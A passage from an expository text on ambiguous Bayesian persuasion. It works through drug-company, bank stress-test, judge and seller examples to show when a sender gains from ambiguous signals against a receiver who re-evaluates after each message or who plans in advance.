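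Beauchêne and colleagues call messages like these *synonyms* because they lead to the same posteriors. The company in their model also judges everything by the worst case, but ambiguity does not hurt it here because the physician prescribes the brand after both messages, whichever signal produced them. Beauchêne and colleagues prove that the sender cannot gain from ambiguity without synonyms. Pahlke adds that the sender never needs more than two signals, or more than two messages for each action. One message per action is not always enough, since merging "works" and "fails" would leave the physician at her prior.

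The physician does badly out of this. Always prescribing the brand earns her 2, and if she had received no report she would have earned 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 from the generic. She would see this herself if she evaluated whole plans before hearing the message:

| Plan | Payoff if the report is true | Payoff if it is reversed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prescribe the generic | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
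| Always prescribe the brand | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do what the report suggests | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Do the opposite | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

She knows that the generic fails 10 per cent of the time, and a plan that ignores the message does equally well under both signals. The ambiguity therefore gives her no reason to avoid the generic before the message arrives. Once it arrives, she considers its worst reading, even though the other message would have had an equally bad reading and the two readings cannot both be right.

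Pahlke argues that a dynamically consistent physician could behave this way if her initial set of beliefs were larger. The set must be *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of a belief about which message will arrive with any of the beliefs she might hold after each one. She then evaluates a plan by assuming the worst after every message, just as she does when a message arrives. In this example, the enlarged set includes the belief that the generic is certain to fail, because that is the worst interpretation of both messages. She becomes consistent only by holding a belief that contradicts the 10 per cent on which both parties agree. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, objects that enlarging the set replaces her original preferences with different ones.

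Cheng also cites an experiment in which Shishkin and Ortoleva gave people a signal of this kind. Most participants chose as a planner would, which Cheng takes as strong evidence for modelling the receiver as a planner. But we would expect the same choices from people who ignored a message they could not decode.

### Why ambiguity fails against a planner

Cheng proves that if the receiver commits to a plan in advance and both parties use maxmin expected utility, the sender gets no more from any ambiguous set of signals than from his best ordinary signal. This result also appears in the published version, *Ambiguous persuasion* (2025).

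Let Π be the set of signals, including all mixtures of them, and let V(π, f) be the receiver's expected payoff from plan f under signal π. She looks for the plan with the highest worst-case payoff. V is linear in the plan and in the signal, so the minimax theorem applies:

max over f of min over π of V(π, f) = min over π of max over f of V(π, f)

Her chosen plan f* is therefore also a best response to some single signal π* in the set. If the sender had committed to π* alone, the receiver would have been willing to follow the same plan. His payoff from the ambiguous set is his worst-case payoff across its signals, which cannot exceed his payoff under π*, so he loses nothing by using π* instead.

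For the physician, π* is an even mixture of the true and reversed reports. It sends each message half the time whether or not the generic works, so it carries no information and her best response is always to prescribe the generic. The company therefore gets no prescriptions from a physician who plans, although the same pair of signals gets it every prescription from one who re-evaluates. The ordinary noisy signal still gets it 40 per cent of prescriptions. With one known signal and a known prior there is no ambiguity, so an ambiguity-averse receiver behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.

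Cheng extends the proof to a broad class of ambiguity-averse preferences for the receiver. The sender and receiver can also differ in which signals they consider possible, provided that the sender's set includes all of the receiver's. But the last step of the proof requires the sender to judge by the worst case. If he puts some weight on better cases, his payoff from the set can exceed his payoff from π*.

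The proof also assumes a single known prior. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, considers parties who share a set of priors and judge by the worst of those too. The receiver's plan must then be a best response to some mixture of prior-and-signal pairs, but a single pair may not be able to reproduce that mixture. For example, in an even mixture of "prior 0.2, laboratory A" and "prior 0.4, laboratory B", A tests one-third of the guilty defendants but four-sevenths of the innocent ones. The sender can't reproduce this by mixing the laboratories, because any mixture would use A equally often for both groups. Cheng proves by a separate argument that ambiguity still doesn't help when there are two states and two actions, but larger cases remain open.

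### A stress test that both sides want to be conclusive

A sender who is less pessimistic can gain from ambiguity even when the receiver plans. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, give the example of a regulator who designs a stress test for banks, which are equally likely to be weak or strong. An investor then chooses between two productive projects and a speculative trade. Each cell gives the regulator's payoff, then the investor's:

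| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Speculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks weak | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Banks strong | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

The investor speculates if her probability that the banks are strong is below 1/5, chooses Project 1 if it is between 1/5 and 1/2, and chooses Project 2 if it is above 1/2. The regulator wants to tell her when the banks are strong, but she will speculate if she becomes sure that they are weak. His best ordinary signal always recommends Project 1 when the banks are weak. When they are strong, it recommends Project 1 a quarter of the time and Project 2 the rest of the time. Her posterior after "Project 1" is then exactly 1/5, and each party's expected payoff is 1.25. The regulator would get 0.5 by revealing nothing and −1 by revealing everything.

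The same signal is a hidden lottery between two noiseless tests. With probability 3/4 the regulator runs a conclusive test, which recommends Project 1 for weak banks and Project 2 for strong ones. With probability 1/4 he runs an empty test, which always recommends Project 1. If the investor follows the recommendations, both parties expect 1.5 from the conclusive test and 0.5 from the empty one. Both would prefer a higher probability of the conclusive test, but then a recommendation of Project 1 would make her too sure that the banks were weak.

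Ambiguity relaxes this limit. Cheng and colleagues use the *smooth* model of ambiguity aversion, in which a person has a best guess at the probability of each signal but does not fully trust it. She scores a plan by

φ⁻¹( Σ m(π) φ(V(π, f)) )

where m(π) is her best guess for signal π, the sum runs over the signals in the set, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary average. If φ is concave, she marks down plans whose payoff varies a lot from one signal to another. Maxmin is the limit as φ becomes more and more concave.

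Let the investor's φ(x) be ln(x + 5) and let the regulator be neutral towards ambiguity. A third party now chooses the test, and both of them put the chance of the conclusive one at 0.78. The investor will choose Project 2 if she hears "Project 2", and compares two plans for what to do if she hears "Project 1":

| Plan after "Project 1" | Conclusive test | Empty test | Ordinary average | Her score |
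|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Project 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Speculate | 2 | −1 | 1.34 | 1.19 |

She would speculate if she trusted the figure of 0.78, but she doesn't, so she prefers Project 1, which leaves her less exposed to the possibility that the test was empty. Her score rises, and the regulator's payoff rises from 1.25 to 1.28. Cheng and colleagues show that no other signal or set of signals would give this regulator a higher payoff.

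The figure of 0.78 comes from the investor's *effective weights*. She plans as an expected-utility maximiser would if each signal's probability were proportional to m(π) φ′(V(π, f)). A concave φ is steeper at low payoffs, so signals that are worse for her get extra weight. Here φ′(x) is 1/(x + 5), so the conclusive test has weight 0.78/6.5 = 0.12 and the empty one has weight 0.22/5.5 = 0.04. The ratio is three to one, as in the best ordinary signal, which she is just willing to follow.

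Ordinary noise raises the regulator's payoff from 0.5 to 1.25, and ambiguity adds another 0.03. Ambiguity would add more if the investor were more averse to it. If she used maxmin, an ambiguity-neutral regulator could offer her a set containing only the conclusive test and his best ordinary signal. She would plan for the ordinary signal, which is the worse of the two for her, and follow the recommendations. By making the conclusive test almost certain to be used, he could bring his payoff as close as he liked to 1.5, the most that any pattern of investment could give him.

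Cheng and colleagues find that the regulator can still gain when he is more ambiguity-averse than the investor, for instance if her φ is the square root of x + 4 and his is the fourth root. His gain therefore need not come from bearing a risk that she dislikes more than he does. Her caution lets him use the better test more often, and this can outweigh his own dislike of ambiguity.

For the sender to benefit from the ambiguous arrangement, he must not know in advance which test will run. Suppose he did, and the investor knew that he did. Whichever test was coming, he could switch to his best ordinary signal, which gives him 1.25, so he would accept the ambiguous arrangement only if it gave him at least that much under each test. But the investor's plan would be a best response to some mixture of the tests, and no such mixture can give the sender more than 1.25 on average. He would therefore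 get exactly 1.25 under each test.

### Why the two parties must agree, and why two actions are too few

The investor's caution helps the regulator only because both prefer the conclusive test. If she had preferred the empty test, her effective weights would have overstated the probability of the conclusive one, and the regulator would have had to use it less often. Cheng and colleagues prove that every ambiguous set that benefits the sender contains two signals that both parties rank the same way, assuming the receiver follows the recommendations. A neutral sender whose best ordinary signal is a mixture of two such signals can gain from ambiguity if the receiver's φ is strictly concave.

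With only two actions, the sender never gains from ambiguity if the receiver plans. If he did, we could average the signals in his set using either the shared best guesses or the receiver's effective weights. An expected-utility maximiser would follow the recommendations of the effective average, so that average cannot give the sender more than his best ordinary signal does. The best-guess average does give him more, so an expected-utility maximiser would not follow it. Yet the receiver would do better following it than following the effective average, which puts more weight on the signals that are bad for her. In the stress test, her payoff is 1.28 from following the best-guess average and 1.25 from following the effective average.

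A judge with two verdicts can't do better by following a signal she would rather disobey than by following one she is willing to obey. Her payoff from following a signal equals her payoff from acquitting everyone, plus her net gain from convicting the defendants labelled "convict". If she would rather disobey "convict", that net gain is negative, so following the signal is worse than acquitting everyone, whereas following any signal she is willing to obey is at least as good. The same reasoning applies to "acquit". With three actions, the investor can benefit from better information without making the best possible use of it.

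Gains from ambiguity are common once there are more actions. Cheng and colleagues consider a seller with several products and a buyer who buys one only if the probability that it is the right one for her is high enough, which always means above 50 per cent. Suppose the seller's best ordinary signal sometimes leads her to buy nothing. A neutral seller then gains from ambiguity if and only if the ratio of his profit to her loss from a mistaken purchase differs between products.

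For example, suppose product 1 earns the seller 2, product 2 earns him 1, and a buyer who should have bought nothing loses 1 by buying either. If the seller recommends product 2 to three such buyers, he earns 3 and they lose 3 in total. If he instead recommended product 1 to two of them and nothing to the third, he would earn 4 and they would lose 2. He cannot do this with an ordinary signal, because "buy product 1" would become too unreliable for buyers to follow, but an ambiguous signal lets him make part of this change. If the ratio of the seller's profit to the buyer's loss were the same for both products, any such change that raised his profit would also raise the buyers' losses.

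The seller's gain disappears if the buyer re-evaluates after each message and buying nothing has the same payoff in every state. When she hears "buy product 1", she worries most about the signal that recommends product 1 too freely, which is the one that the seller wants to use more. Planning therefore protects some receivers from ambiguity but makes others easier to persuade with it. The table shows whether ambiguity can improve on the best ordinary signal when the receiver is ambiguity-averse enough and the sender is neutral:

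| Sender and receiver | Receiver re-evaluates after the message | Receiver plans in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor and judge | no | no |
| Drug company and physician | yes | no |
| Seller of two unequal products and buyer | no | yes |
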